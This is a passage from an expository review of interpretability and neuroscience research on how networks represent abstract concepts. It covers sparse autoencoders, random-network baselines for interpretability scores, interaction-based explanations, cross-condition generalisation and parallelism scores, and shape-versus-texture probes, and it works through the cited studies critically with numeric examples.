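Each dⱼ is a learned direction, zⱼ is the strength of that direction in this input, and b is a constant. Together the directions form a dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept. In the standard version, training minimises

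‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Some newer versions, such as TopK, instead allow only a fixed number of non-zero entries.

This objective can favour the less abstract description. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for red shapes and −1 for blue ones, and the second is 1 for squares and −1 for circles. A dictionary with the entries "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" reconstructs a red square, at (1, 1), from two entries of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A four-entry dictionary with one entry for each combination, such as "red square", reconstructs the same point from a single entry of strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries are perfectly accurate, so the lower penalty makes training favour the second. That dictionary has no entry for squares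 in general, even though a linear probe would read shape from this layer without error.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five vision models, including DINOv2, using the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. One dictionary for DINOv2 had 16,000 entries, including one for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals and one that was active on barbers but not on their customers.

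Fel and colleagues also found that standard SAEs are unstable. When they retrained an SAE on the same data with a different random seed, many of the dictionary entries changed. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, then averaged the pairs' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the average was 0.54. They suggest reading this as roughly half of the concepts surviving and half being replaced, but the average would be the same if every direction had turned by 57 degrees.

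To fix this, they require every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with no negative weights. A standard SAE can place an entry anywhere, including in directions the network never produces. Averaging over every activation vector would take too much computation, so they use 32,000 cluster centres found by k-means and allow small deviations from the averages. This version had a stability of 0.93 and rebuilt the activations about as well as TopK, explaining 89.3 per cent of their variance compared with 89.5. Some of the stability may come from how the entries are initialised. In the published code outline, each entry starts at a cluster centre, so runs that share the centres start from the same dictionary.

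A stable dictionary can still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known concepts. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether some dictionary entry was active exactly when a given object was present. On DINOv2, the new SAE averaged 94 per cent accuracy and the standard TopK SAE averaged 81 per cent. The TopK result is weaker than it looks, because the collages drew on sets of 9 to 20 objects, and with a set of 20, answering "absent" every time would already score 80 per cent.

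### The same scores from a random network

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, too many to inspect by hand. For language models, researchers usually have another language model inspect them. This model reads passages in which an entry is active and writes a short description, such as "legal terms". A model then uses the description to predict where else the entry is active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the entry's interpretability score.

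Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculated these scores for networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on both the original and the randomised models. The two sets of scores were similar for the largest model and differed more for the small ones. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance.

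A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, which probably explains much of the result. An SAE can then find an entry that is active on only one word, which makes the entry easy to describe. Heap and colleagues tested this explanation by using entropy to measure how widely each entry's activity spreads over different words. An entry active on a single word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on four words has 2 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but it was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way.

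An interpretability score therefore shows that someone can describe when an entry is active, but not that the network learned the concept or that the concept is abstract. By this report's definition, an entry for one word is hardly an abstraction, because it does not treat different inputs alike. The spread over words comes closer to measuring abstraction, although an entry active on four unrelated words would also have 2 bits. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores fail to show that SAEs find more in trained models than in randomised ones, not that SAEs find nothing more. Comparing an SAE's scores with those from a randomised copy of the network serves the same purpose as the untrained-network baseline for probes.

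In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 but fixed some of the SAEs' parts at random values. In one version, every direction in the dictionary had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The dictionary's entries had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, and this version was about as useful for editing facts in the model's output.

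However, a direction held to a cosine of 0.8 can still turn by 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Versions with completely fixed parts did worse on most tests. They explained 58 to 60 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for the full SAE. When the random part was the encoder, which decides when each entry is active, only about 30 per cent of entries had an interpretability score above 0.7. But an SAE with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as the full SAE, on a test of whether a single entry could identify a concept such as a person's profession. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of entries, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

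Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and almost all of them when every direction was equally common. Nobody knows how many directions a real network has, so they may be more or less crowded than in this test. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

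### Interactions between image regions

Network Dissection and SAEs list concepts but don't directly test whether those concepts carry over to new data. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has tried to do both. They split a network's output into the effects of groups of image regions, then check which effects recur on test images.

The method divides an image into n regions and masks some of them, for example by filling them with an average colour. Let v(T) be the network's score for the correct label when only the regions in the set T are visible. The group usually uses the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to that label. The Harsanyi interaction of a set of regions S, named after the economist and game theorist John Harsanyi, is

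I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum covers every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The interaction is the part of the score that appears only when all the regions in S are visible together. Suppose a photograph of a cat has three regions, showing its ears, whiskers and tail.

| Visible regions | Score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
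| None | 0 | |
| Ears | 1 | 1 |
| Whiskers | 1 | 1 |
| Tail | 1 | 1 |
| Ears and whiskers | 5 | 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 |
| Ears and tail | 2 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Whiskers and tail | 2 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| All three | 7 | 7 − 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1 |

The ears and whiskers together add 3 to the score beyond what they add separately, while the tail hardly interacts with either. The order of an interaction is the number of regions in it, so the interaction between ears and whiskers has order two. The seven interactions add up to 7, the score of the whole image. The score of any masked version is the sum of the interactions whose regions are all visible.

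This exact match follows from the definition of the interactions and would hold for any function, including a table of random numbers, though the group presents it as a guarantee that the interactions are faithful to the network. The stronger argument is that few interactions are large. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, found that 80 to 95 per cent of interactions were close to zero, and reasoned that a list this short is more likely to reflect what the network has learned.

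Some simple rules still produce long lists. If a network gives a score of 1 whenever at least one of three regions is visible, all seven interactions are 1 or −1. To shorten such lists, the group later added a second type of interaction, which takes effect when any of its regions is visible, and chose the mixture of the two types that minimises the total size of the interactions. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes had on average between 10 and 79 large interactions per input, out of a possible 1,024 or 2,048. The 100 largest explained 99.7 per cent of the variance in the networks' scores on masked inputs. The procedure favours short lists, so not all of this sparsity comes from the networks.

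### Simple and complex interactions on new data

To measure generalisation, Zhou and colleagues averaged each interaction over the training images of a class and again over its test images. They compared the two sets of averages using the Jaccard similarity, which is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones. If two interactions average 3 and 1 in training and 2 and 2 in testing, the similarity is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.6. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on two tables of data, simple interactions had more similar training and test averages than complex ones did. Networks trained with more wrong labels, up to 30 per cent, had stronger complex interactions. This fits with memorisation, since a network can pick out one mislabelled image only by details that other images do not share.

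Part of the difference between simple and complex interactions may come from how they are calculated. An interaction among m regions combines 2ᵐ scores, so if each score has an independent random error of the same size, the variance of the total error doubles with each added region. Zhou and colleagues derive a similar exponential growth for noise in the input and use it to explain why complex interactions generalise poorly. This growth would also make complex interactions match less well between training and test images, even if the network treated both in the same way.

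Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, followed the interactions during training. While the gap between training and test loss stayed near zero, the initial random interactions disappeared and the networks learned mostly simple ones. Once the gap began to grow, the networks learned mainly medium-order interactions. Random noise has the same pattern because there are more medium-sized groups. Ten regions, for example, form 10 groups of one, 252 groups of five and one group of ten. Adding noise to the weights of a trained network also produced mostly medium-order interactions. Cheng and colleagues stress that this is a general trend and cannot show whether a particular interaction generalises.

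In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, in half and trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on each half. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also large in the second and had the same sign. Over 70 per cent of the first-order effects generalised, but only 32.75 per cent of the sixth-order ones did.

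Shortcuts would pass this test too, since two networks that each learned the colour rule would share its interactions. The test could also favour shortcuts over abstractions. A network can use colour by adding up evidence from separate regions, which gives first-order interactions, but judging whether two shapes are the same needs an interaction of at least order two. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's order is not the same as how difficult it is for people. In their example, a large ball has a higher order than a small one because it covers more of the image, although both are equally easy to understand.

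Interactions that recur across varied images are better candidates for abstractions. Zhang and colleagues marked nine parts of the face, such as the eyes and nose, in 50 photographs of people with glasses. For a ResNet-50 trained to detect glasses, the 100 most frequent interactions included 83 per cent of the large ones in an average photograph, so the network often responded to the same combinations of parts in different faces. Because someone must mark the parts by hand, this test loses some of the advantage of not choosing concepts first.

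### What to put in place of a masked region

All these results depend on how the researchers mask a region. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), from outside the group, notes that every method that explains a network by removing parts of its input is sensitive to the values that replace them. No fill is neutral for every network. For example, a grey patch can look like a wall or a road, and its edges can look like an object.

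In the cat example, suppose a different fill raises the score for the ears alone from 1 to 3 and leaves all the other scores unchanged. The interaction between ears and whiskers falls from 3 to 1, the one between ears and tail falls from 0 to −2, and the one among all three regions rises from 1 to 3. The largest interaction is now among all three regions instead of between ears and whiskers, although the network and the photograph are the same.

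To address the problem, the group's *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) proposes learning the fill values instead of fixing them in advance. The group's later papers still use fixed values, but different ones. Cheng and colleagues fill image regions with the average colour of all the images. Zhang and colleagues instead replace a region's activations in an early layer with a fixed vector, which avoids drawing a visible patch but makes the result depend on the choice of layer. Complex interactions generalised less well than simple ones in both studies, so the trend probably does not depend on one particular fill. The list of interactions for a single image is less reliable, because changing the score for one masked image alters every interaction that includes all the regions left visible in it.

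## Whether a concept has the same direction in every context

A network can encode one concept in different ways for different kinds of input, and an ordinary probe may miss this. A probe trained on red and blue shapes together can find a boundary that separates squares from circles in both colours, even when the network represents shape differently in each colour. Neuroscientists have developed a stricter test, which trains a linear classifier in some contexts, such as red shapes, and tests it in others, such as blue shapes.

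In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call the classifier's accuracy in the new contexts cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). For the coloured shapes, CCGP is the average of the accuracy from training on red and testing on blue and the accuracy from the reverse. They count a concept as abstract if its CCGP is significantly higher than it would be if each combination of shape and colour had a random position among the activations. With random positions and many activations, an ordinary probe would still succeed, but a boundary learned from red shapes would not help classify blue ones.

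The parallelism score measures how similar a concept's direction is across contexts, without training a classifier. The direction of shape in red is the average activation vector for red squares minus the average for red circles, and the direction in blue is the same difference for blue squares and circles. The score is the cosine similarity between the two directions.

Suppose a layer has two activations, with the following averages.

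| | Circles | Squares | Shape direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Blue | (0, 3) | (1.2, 4.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |

Both directions have a length of 2, so the parallelism score is (2 × 1.2 + 0 × 1.6)/(2 × 2), or 0.6. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how often a classifier trained on the red shapes will mislabel the blue ones:

transfer error ≈ Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ)

Here α is the parallelism score, ‖u‖ is the distance between the averages for blue squares and blue circles, and σ is the standard deviation of the blue activations along the red shape direction. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When σ is 0.5, the error is Φ(−1.2), or about 11.5 per cent. It would be 2.3 per cent if the two directions were parallel and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, if they were perpendicular.

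The formula assumes that the blue activations are roughly normally distributed along the red direction and that the classifier's boundary has been moved to the midpoint between the blue squares and the blue circles. Moving the boundary makes the transfer easier. In the example, the boundary learned from red shapes is where the first activation equals 1, but the blue midpoint is at 0.6. If the boundary stayed at 1, the classifier would mislabel about 34 per cent of the blue squares and 2 per cent of the blue circles, an average error of 18 per cent.

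Parallel directions therefore do not guarantee a high CCGP, because changing the colour can also move the activations along the shape direction. If the blue circles were at (3, 3) and the blue squares at (5, 3), the shape direction would be (2, 0) in both colours and the parallelism score would be 1, its maximum. But the boundary learned from the red shapes would still be at 1, so the classifier would label every blue shape a square. Bernardi and colleagues point out this problem, and add that transfer can also fail if the classes are much closer together in the new context. If the blue squares and circles were only 0.4 apart, the error would be 34 per cent even with parallel directions and a re-centred boundary.

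### Monkeys learning hidden rules

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys, in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four familiar pictures and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct action earned a drink for two of the pictures and nothing for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning and the correct action reversed for every picture. After the monkeys had experienced the change with one picture, they did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had evidently inferred that the whole set of rules had changed.

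Four pictures and two sets of rules make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to the rule set, the reward and the correct action, and most of the others have no obvious meaning. An ordinary linear classifier could decode nearly all 35 splits from the neurons' activity, but few had a high CCGP. Just before a picture appeared, the rule set and the previous trial's reward had a high CCGP in all three brain areas. The previous trial's action had a high CCGP in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although an ordinary classifier could decode it there too.

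The contrast was clearest after the picture appeared, when an ordinary classifier could read the rule set from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy but CCGP was at chance. This means that a classifier trained on some conditions could not identify the rule set in the others.

Geometry also seemed to matter for the monkeys' performance. When they made a mistake, CCGP for the rule set was 10.7 percentage points lower in the hippocampus and 6.9 and 6.5 points lower in the prefrontal areas. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier also fell, by 6.9, 6.3 and 5.3 points, but these changes were not significant, and the estimates were about three times as uncertain as those for CCGP. The data therefore link mistakes to a lower CCGP but do not show that the geometry changed more than the amount of readable information.

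Bernardi and colleagues tested the method on a system with known concepts, a small network trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were greater than 4. There are 35 ways to split the eight digits into two equal groups, and an ordinary classifier could read any of them from the last hidden layer with nearly perfect accuracy. The classifier's accuracy therefore could not identify the two groupings that the network had been trained to report. CCGP could identify them, because only those two had a CCGP significantly above that of a random arrangement.

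The network had already been trained on the digits held out from the classifier, and the monkeys had already experienced the test conditions. A network can't infer from an unfamiliar digit's shape whether it is odd. CCGP shows how a network or brain has arranged what it has already learned, and Bernardi and colleagues explicitly assume that this arrangement predicts behaviour well in truly new situations.

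The monkeys in the previous study had finished learning before the recordings began. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded prefrontal activity in two macaques starting with their first session on a task. Each trial showed a colour and then a shape. Blue followed by a square or green followed by a diamond brought a reward, and the other two combinations did not. Once the monkeys knew this rule, the researchers introduced pink and khaki, which worked the same way as blue and green.

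The researchers then trained a classifier to tell squares from diamonds on trials with the old colours and tested it on trials with the new ones, and vice versa. This cross-set accuracy rose as the monkeys learned, until it was close to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. Ordinary accuracy did not change significantly, so the neurons carried about as much readable information on shape as before but encoded it more consistently across the two sets of colours. The same happened for the rule that the colour signalled. The evidence is moderate, with p-values of 0.032 for shape and 0.023 for the rule in one-sided tests. The electrodes also moved between sessions, so the recordings at each stage of learning came from different neurons.

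As the monkeys learned the original task, classifiers became worse at reading the colour, the shape and the shape's irrelevant width, but not the combination that predicted the reward. In the study by Bernardi and colleagues, several variables were also abstract, but nearly every grouping remained readable. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the training may explain the difference. Their monkeys practised one fixed task, while other experiments often switch between rules, so that information irrelevant in one block of trials becomes relevant in the next. A brain can therefore form abstract representations without discarding other information, although it may discard that information when it isn't useful.

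### How training makes directions parallel

Yang and colleagues tracked the parallelism score of a convolutional network as it trained on 3D Shapes, a dataset of images of coloured objects in a room. The score rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. Earlier theories had predicted a score of 1 at the end of training.

To explain such results, they divide the shape direction into a part that is the same in both colours and a part that reverses when the colour changes. In the example above, the shared part is the average of the two directions, (1.6, 0.8), and the reversing part is half their difference, (0.4, −0.8). Their squared lengths are 3.2 and 0.8. The ratio of the reversing part to the shared part, ν, is therefore 0.25, and the parallelism score follows from it:

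α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν) = 0.75/1.25 = 0.6

Researchers can calculate the same ratio for the input images and for the labels. Labels that encode shape and colour separately have a ν of zero, because the label for "square" is the same for red and blue shapes. Targets such as the next word in a text can have a higher ν.

Yang and colleagues solve the training process exactly for a simplified network, which has one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. There are two concepts with two values each, and all four combinations are equally common. The effects of shape, colour and their combination on the data are at right angles to one another. The output layer is always the best possible one for the current hidden layer, as if it learned much faster. At the end of training, the hidden layer's ratio is then

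ν(final) = √(ν(inputs) × ν(labels))

If either the inputs or the labels have a ν of zero, the final score is 1. If the inputs have a ν of 1, which means their shape directions are perpendicular, and the labels have a ν of 0.25, the final ν is 0.5 and the score is 0.33.

If each layer contributes equally to the change, adding layers brings the last hidden layer's score closer to the labels' score. With these inputs and labels, the last of four hidden layers would score 0.50, and the score would approach 0.6 with more layers. Depth increases abstraction only if the labels are more abstract than the inputs.

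In this model, the starting weights affect how the score changes during training but not its final value. With very small starting weights, the score can rise almost to 1 and stay there for a long time before it falls to its final value. Two networks trained on the same data could therefore have different scores simply because training stopped before either score had settled.

Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide layers, applying a nonlinear function, either a sigmoid-like one or ReLU (which turns negative values into zero), never raises a positive score and usually lowers it. ReLU also makes the final score depend more on the inputs and less on the labels. With separate labels for shape and colour, a linear network always ends with a score of 1. Under some further assumptions about symmetry, a ReLU network reaches 1 only if the inputs' score is at least zero. If the shape directions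 in the inputs are almost opposite, its final score can approach −1.

Small convolutional networks trained on 3D Shapes followed the main predictions, although they broke many of the assumptions. Deeper networks ended with higher scores, and later layers scored higher than earlier ones. In two large pretrained models, Yang and colleagues removed a nonlinear function from the block just before the layer they were measuring. In DINOv3, a vision model, the score for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. In Google's Gemma 4, the score rose for all 18 concepts tested, such as the change from an English word to its Spanish translation. The practical benefit was small, since classifiers transferred about 1 percentage point better on average.

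### Is three the same in dots, fingers and digits?

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether vision models encode a concept in the same direction across contexts as different as a handwritten 3 and a photograph of three raised fingers, which have almost nothing in common except the number. This is a harder test than whether red and blue squares share a direction, because those squares look much alike.

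They studied 46 pretrained models, including CLIP, SigLIP, DINO, masked autoencoders such as MAE, and networks trained on labelled images. They treated each of ten concepts as a change from one value to another. For the change from two to three, the contexts were drawings of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and computer-generated spheres. For the change from young to old, the contexts were faces and hands. Seven of the concepts were attributes such as clean and dirty, with contexts such as kitchens and carpets.

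Ideally, each comparison would use two images that differ only in the concept. Such pairs rarely exist, because a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in slant and thickness. Sonthalia and colleagues approximated them by taking equal numbers of images with each value of the concept within each context and matching them one to one to minimize the total distance between the matched activation vectors. The difference between the two vectors in a pair approximates how the activation changes when a 2 becomes a 3.

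Their main measure, direction consistency, is the average cosine similarity between these individual differences and an average direction. Within a context, they compare each pair's difference with the average of the other pairs' differences. Across contexts, they compare each pair's difference in one context, such as fingers, with the average direction from another, such as digits.

As a baseline, they replaced the matched pairs with random pairs of images from all the contexts for that concept. They counted a direction as detectable if its consistency was significantly higher than this baseline after correcting for the number of tests. A concept's fragmentation score is the share of context pairs across which its direction is undetectable, so it is 0 if the direction is detectable across every pair and 1 if it is detectable across none.

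Within a single context, a direction was detectable in 99.1 per cent of the 2,530 tests. Across contexts, it was detectable in only 52.2 per cent of 13,984 tests, and this rate varied widely between concepts.

| Change | Detectable across contexts |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 77.2% |
| Ripe to unripe | 68.5% |
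| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Cooked to raw | 44.7% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

The overall figure gives more weight to concepts with many contexts. A concept with ten contexts contributes 90 comparisons per model, because each pair of contexts is compared both ways, while age contributes two. Weighting the ten concepts equally gives an average of 67 per cent. The threshold for significance was also stricter for concepts with more contexts, and the seven attributes had only 30 images for each value in each context, compared with 100 for numbers. Some directions may therefore exist but be too weak to detect in samples of this size.

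Sonthalia and colleagues point out that the concepts that transferred best have similar visual cues in every context. Dogs and horses differ in shape in both photographs and sketches. Old faces and old hands both have wrinkles, so a shared direction for age could be a direction for wrinkles. The change from foggy to sunny probably raises the contrast of most photographs, whatever they show. The concept of number is a better test, at least between digits and fingers, because no obvious surface statistic changes the same way in both.

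### How similar the directions are

The next table shows direction consistency for the change from two to three. In each cell, the first number is for a vision transformer trained on labelled images and the second is for CLIP. A dash means the value was indistinguishable from the baseline.

| Direction taken from | Tested on dots | Tested on fingers | Tested on digits | Tested on spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
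| Dots | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.04 / 0.11 | – / 0.17 | 0.05 / 0.29 |
| Fingers | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.59 / 0.74 | – / 0.23 | – / 0.25 |
| Digits | 0.03 / 0.13 | – / 0.26 | 0.45 / 0.66 | – / 0.17 |
| Spheres | – / 0.21 | – / 0.26 | – / 0.16 | 0.46 / 0.72 |

The supervised transformer had a clear direction within every context, but it had no detectable direction in eight of the 12 comparisons across contexts, a fragmentation score of 0.67. CLIP's score was 0. The difference was even larger for clean and dirty, where the supervised transformer lacked a detectable direction in 11 of the 12 comparisons and CLIP lacked one in only one comparison.

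DINOv3, which was trained on images without captions or labels, had detectable shared directions among dots, fingers and spheres, but none that involved digits. In CLIP and SigLIP, digits shared directions with all the other formats, perhaps because these models' training captions can use the same word for the numeral and the quantity. But the three models also differ in other ways, including their training images.

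CLIP's directions for the change from two to three differ widely between contexts, even though its fragmentation score is 0. Their cosine similarities range from 0.08 to 0.29, which correspond to angles of 85 to 73 degrees, while parallel directions would have an angle of zero. Such low similarities can be statistically significant because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The supervised transformer's four significant similarities are only 0.03 to 0.05.

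However, these values understate how similar the average directions are. Direction consistency compares an average with individual pairs, whose differences also reflect slant, lighting and other details. These details lower the values within a context too, so dividing a value across contexts by the value within the context being tested removes most of their effect and gives a rough estimate of the parallelism score. For CLIP's digits and fingers, the estimate is 0.35 whichever context is tested (0.23/0.66 and 0.26/0.74), so by this estimate the two directions are clearly related but far from parallel. The estimate is about 0.7 for SigLIP's dots and spheres, and less than 0.1 for the supervised transformer's dots and fingers.

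Sonthalia and colleagues also found that models whose directions were more consistent within contexts had more consistent directions across contexts. Kendall's rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.38 to 0.89, depending on the concept. They interpret this as a gradual convergence on abstract directions, but do not claim that consistency within contexts causes consistency across them, or the reverse. Part of the correlation may come from the measure. If irrelevant details change one model's activations less than another's, that model will score higher on both kinds of consistency, even if the angle between the average directions for different contexts is the same in both models.

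Sonthalia and colleagues used a direction from one context to classify images in another, after estimating the new context's midpoint from five images of each value. Accuracy was higher for models with more consistent directions across contexts, with rank correlations of 0.77 for numbers, 0.66 for cleanliness and 0.53 for fog and sun. This test is easier than a strict test of CCGP because it re-centres the boundary, as the formula by Yang and colleagues does.

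The main weakness of the method is its approximate pairs, which Sonthalia and colleagues list as a limitation. Matching similar images reduces the irrelevant differences within each pair, but it cannot change the average direction, because the average difference equals the mean of one group minus the mean of the other however the images are paired. Suppose the photographs of dirty kitchens and bedrooms are also darker than those of clean ones. The direction from clean to dirty will then include darkness in both contexts, and the model will appear, by this measure, to have an abstract concept of dirt.

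MAE may be an example of this. Its directions from clean to dirty had a consistency of about 0.6 between kitchens and rooms, almost as high as within each and much higher than CLIP's 0.2. But for two and three, it had detectable shared directions only between dots and spheres. Vaze and colleagues found that MAE's activations clustered mainly by colour, so a difference in colour or lighting could explain the result for kitchens and rooms.

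The matching also uses each model's own distances, so two models may be tested on different pairs. Generated images that differ only in the number of spheres would avoid both problems.

The way the average direction is calculated makes it detectable whenever the centres of the two groups are far enough apart. An ordinary linear probe would usually succeed in the same cases, which makes the high success rate within contexts less surprising. Most of the new information therefore comes from the comparisons across contexts.

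### Parallel directions and behaviour

If parallel directions help a network apply a concept in new situations, networks with higher parallelism scores should generalise better. Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) tested this on 64 tasks in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*. Each task combined a logical rule, a sensory rule and a motor rule. For example, participants might have to judge whether two stimuli were both red and answer with a particular finger. People who had practised four tasks were 88 per cent accurate on those and 84 per cent on the other 60.

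Brain scans showed parallel directions for all three types of rule, mostly in different regions for each type. In the regions where the parallelism score was significant, it averaged 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules. Low scores therefore occur in brains as well as in artificial networks, although scanner noise lowers the scores measured in brains.

Ito and colleagues also trained small networks on simpler tasks that used only one or two of the rules at a time, then tested them on the full tasks without further training. During this pretraining, the parallelism score had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the full tasks. But two quantities that both increase during training will usually be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Networks pretrained on both single rules and pairs of rules were 92 per cent accurate, compared with 71 per cent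 for networks pretrained only on pairs. Their parallelism scores were not significantly higher, so something other than parallel directions must have contributed to the improvement.

del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, compared networks trained on different data. Their transformer received an image of several objects and a description with a missing word, such as the shape of one object, which it had to fill in. Some combinations of colour and shape were missing from training. With eight colours in the training data, the network named the shape correctly in almost none of the new combinations, although guessing would give 33 per cent. With 216 colours, its accuracy was 89 percentage points higher.

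Across the networks of del Río and colleagues, the parallelism score had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on new combinations. Accuracy was also higher when colour gave less information about shape in the training set (a correlation of −0.79), and so was the parallelism score. They suggest that more varied data produce parallel directions, which help the network generalise. The correlations fit this explanation, but they would also appear if more varied data made directions more parallel and improved accuracy separately.

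To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change the geometry itself. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) did this with language models, using a text version of the monkeys' task. The models saw one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and chose left or right. Occasionally, the correct answer reversed for all four words without warning. A model that inferred the reversal from a single error would get the next word right, while one that learned each word separately would get it wrong.

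Zeng and Wang tested 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and found this kind of inference in 16.2 per cent of sessions. In those sessions, the CCGP for the current rule set, tested on words the classifier had not trained on, was 0.85, compared with 0.75 in the other sessions, and the parallelism score was 0.50, compared with 0.41. Ordinary decoding accuracy was also higher, at 0.86 compared with 0.79, which was not the case in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex during learning. Larger models inferred the reversal more often, so some of these differences may be due to model size.

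They then trained the models to make the directions for the rule set, the response and the outcome more parallel, without training them to predict the right answers. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent, and accuracy on the first word after the error rose from 45 to 63 per cent. Constraining only the lower layers had little effect, while constraining only the higher layers worked about as well as constraining all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the task raised the share of sessions with inference further, to 76.1 per cent. It also made the directions more parallel, although the training did not require this.

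This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Zeng and Wang changed the geometry and the behaviour changed with it. But their training method requires information about which rule set applies on each trial, so the models may also have learned to distinguish the rule sets better. Training other models with the same information but without making the directions parallel would show how much of the improvement comes from the geometry.

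## Whether the network uses what it encodes

Zeng and Wang had to change their models' geometry to learn whether it affected the answers. Any concept that a probe finds needs the same kind of test, because a network can encode a concept without using it to answer. Research on shape and texture provided an early example in vision.

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually follow texture when shape and texture conflict. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) used linear probes to test whether these networks encode shape at all. They ran the cue-conflict images through frozen copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 and trained separate probes to identify the shape category and the texture category. Guessing among the 16 categories would give 6.25 per cent accuracy. The table compares probes on the last convolutional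 layer with the networks' own answers.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe names the shape | 77.9% | 66.2% |
| Probe names the texture | 65.6% | 80.9% |
| Network names the shape | 19.3% | 16.3% |
| Network names the texture | 32.1% | 41.1% |

In AlexNet, probes decoded shape more accurately than texture, yet the network classified images by texture more often than by shape. The probes were trained on labelled conflict images, while the networks were trained only on photographs. The shape and texture probes both had this advantage, so it can't explain why AlexNet's outputs favoured the feature that was harder to decode.

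Shape became harder for a probe to read in the final layers, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that these layers remove it. In ResNet-50, the drop occurs where the network averages each feature over the whole image. Averaging discards the spatial arrangement of the features, but it also leaves the probe with far fewer activations.

Training affects which feature a network uses. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 62.2 per cent when researchers distorted the colours of the training images, added blur and noise, cropped less and trained for longer. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

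In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) measured how much of an object's outline a network encodes. They froze a ResNet-50 and trained a small three-layer convolutional readout to mark which pixels of a photograph belong to an object. They trained another readout to classify every pixel. They scored both by the average intersection over union between the predicted and true regions.

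| ResNet-50 | Object or background | Class of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 58.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Trained on the task itself | 82.2% | 68.1% |

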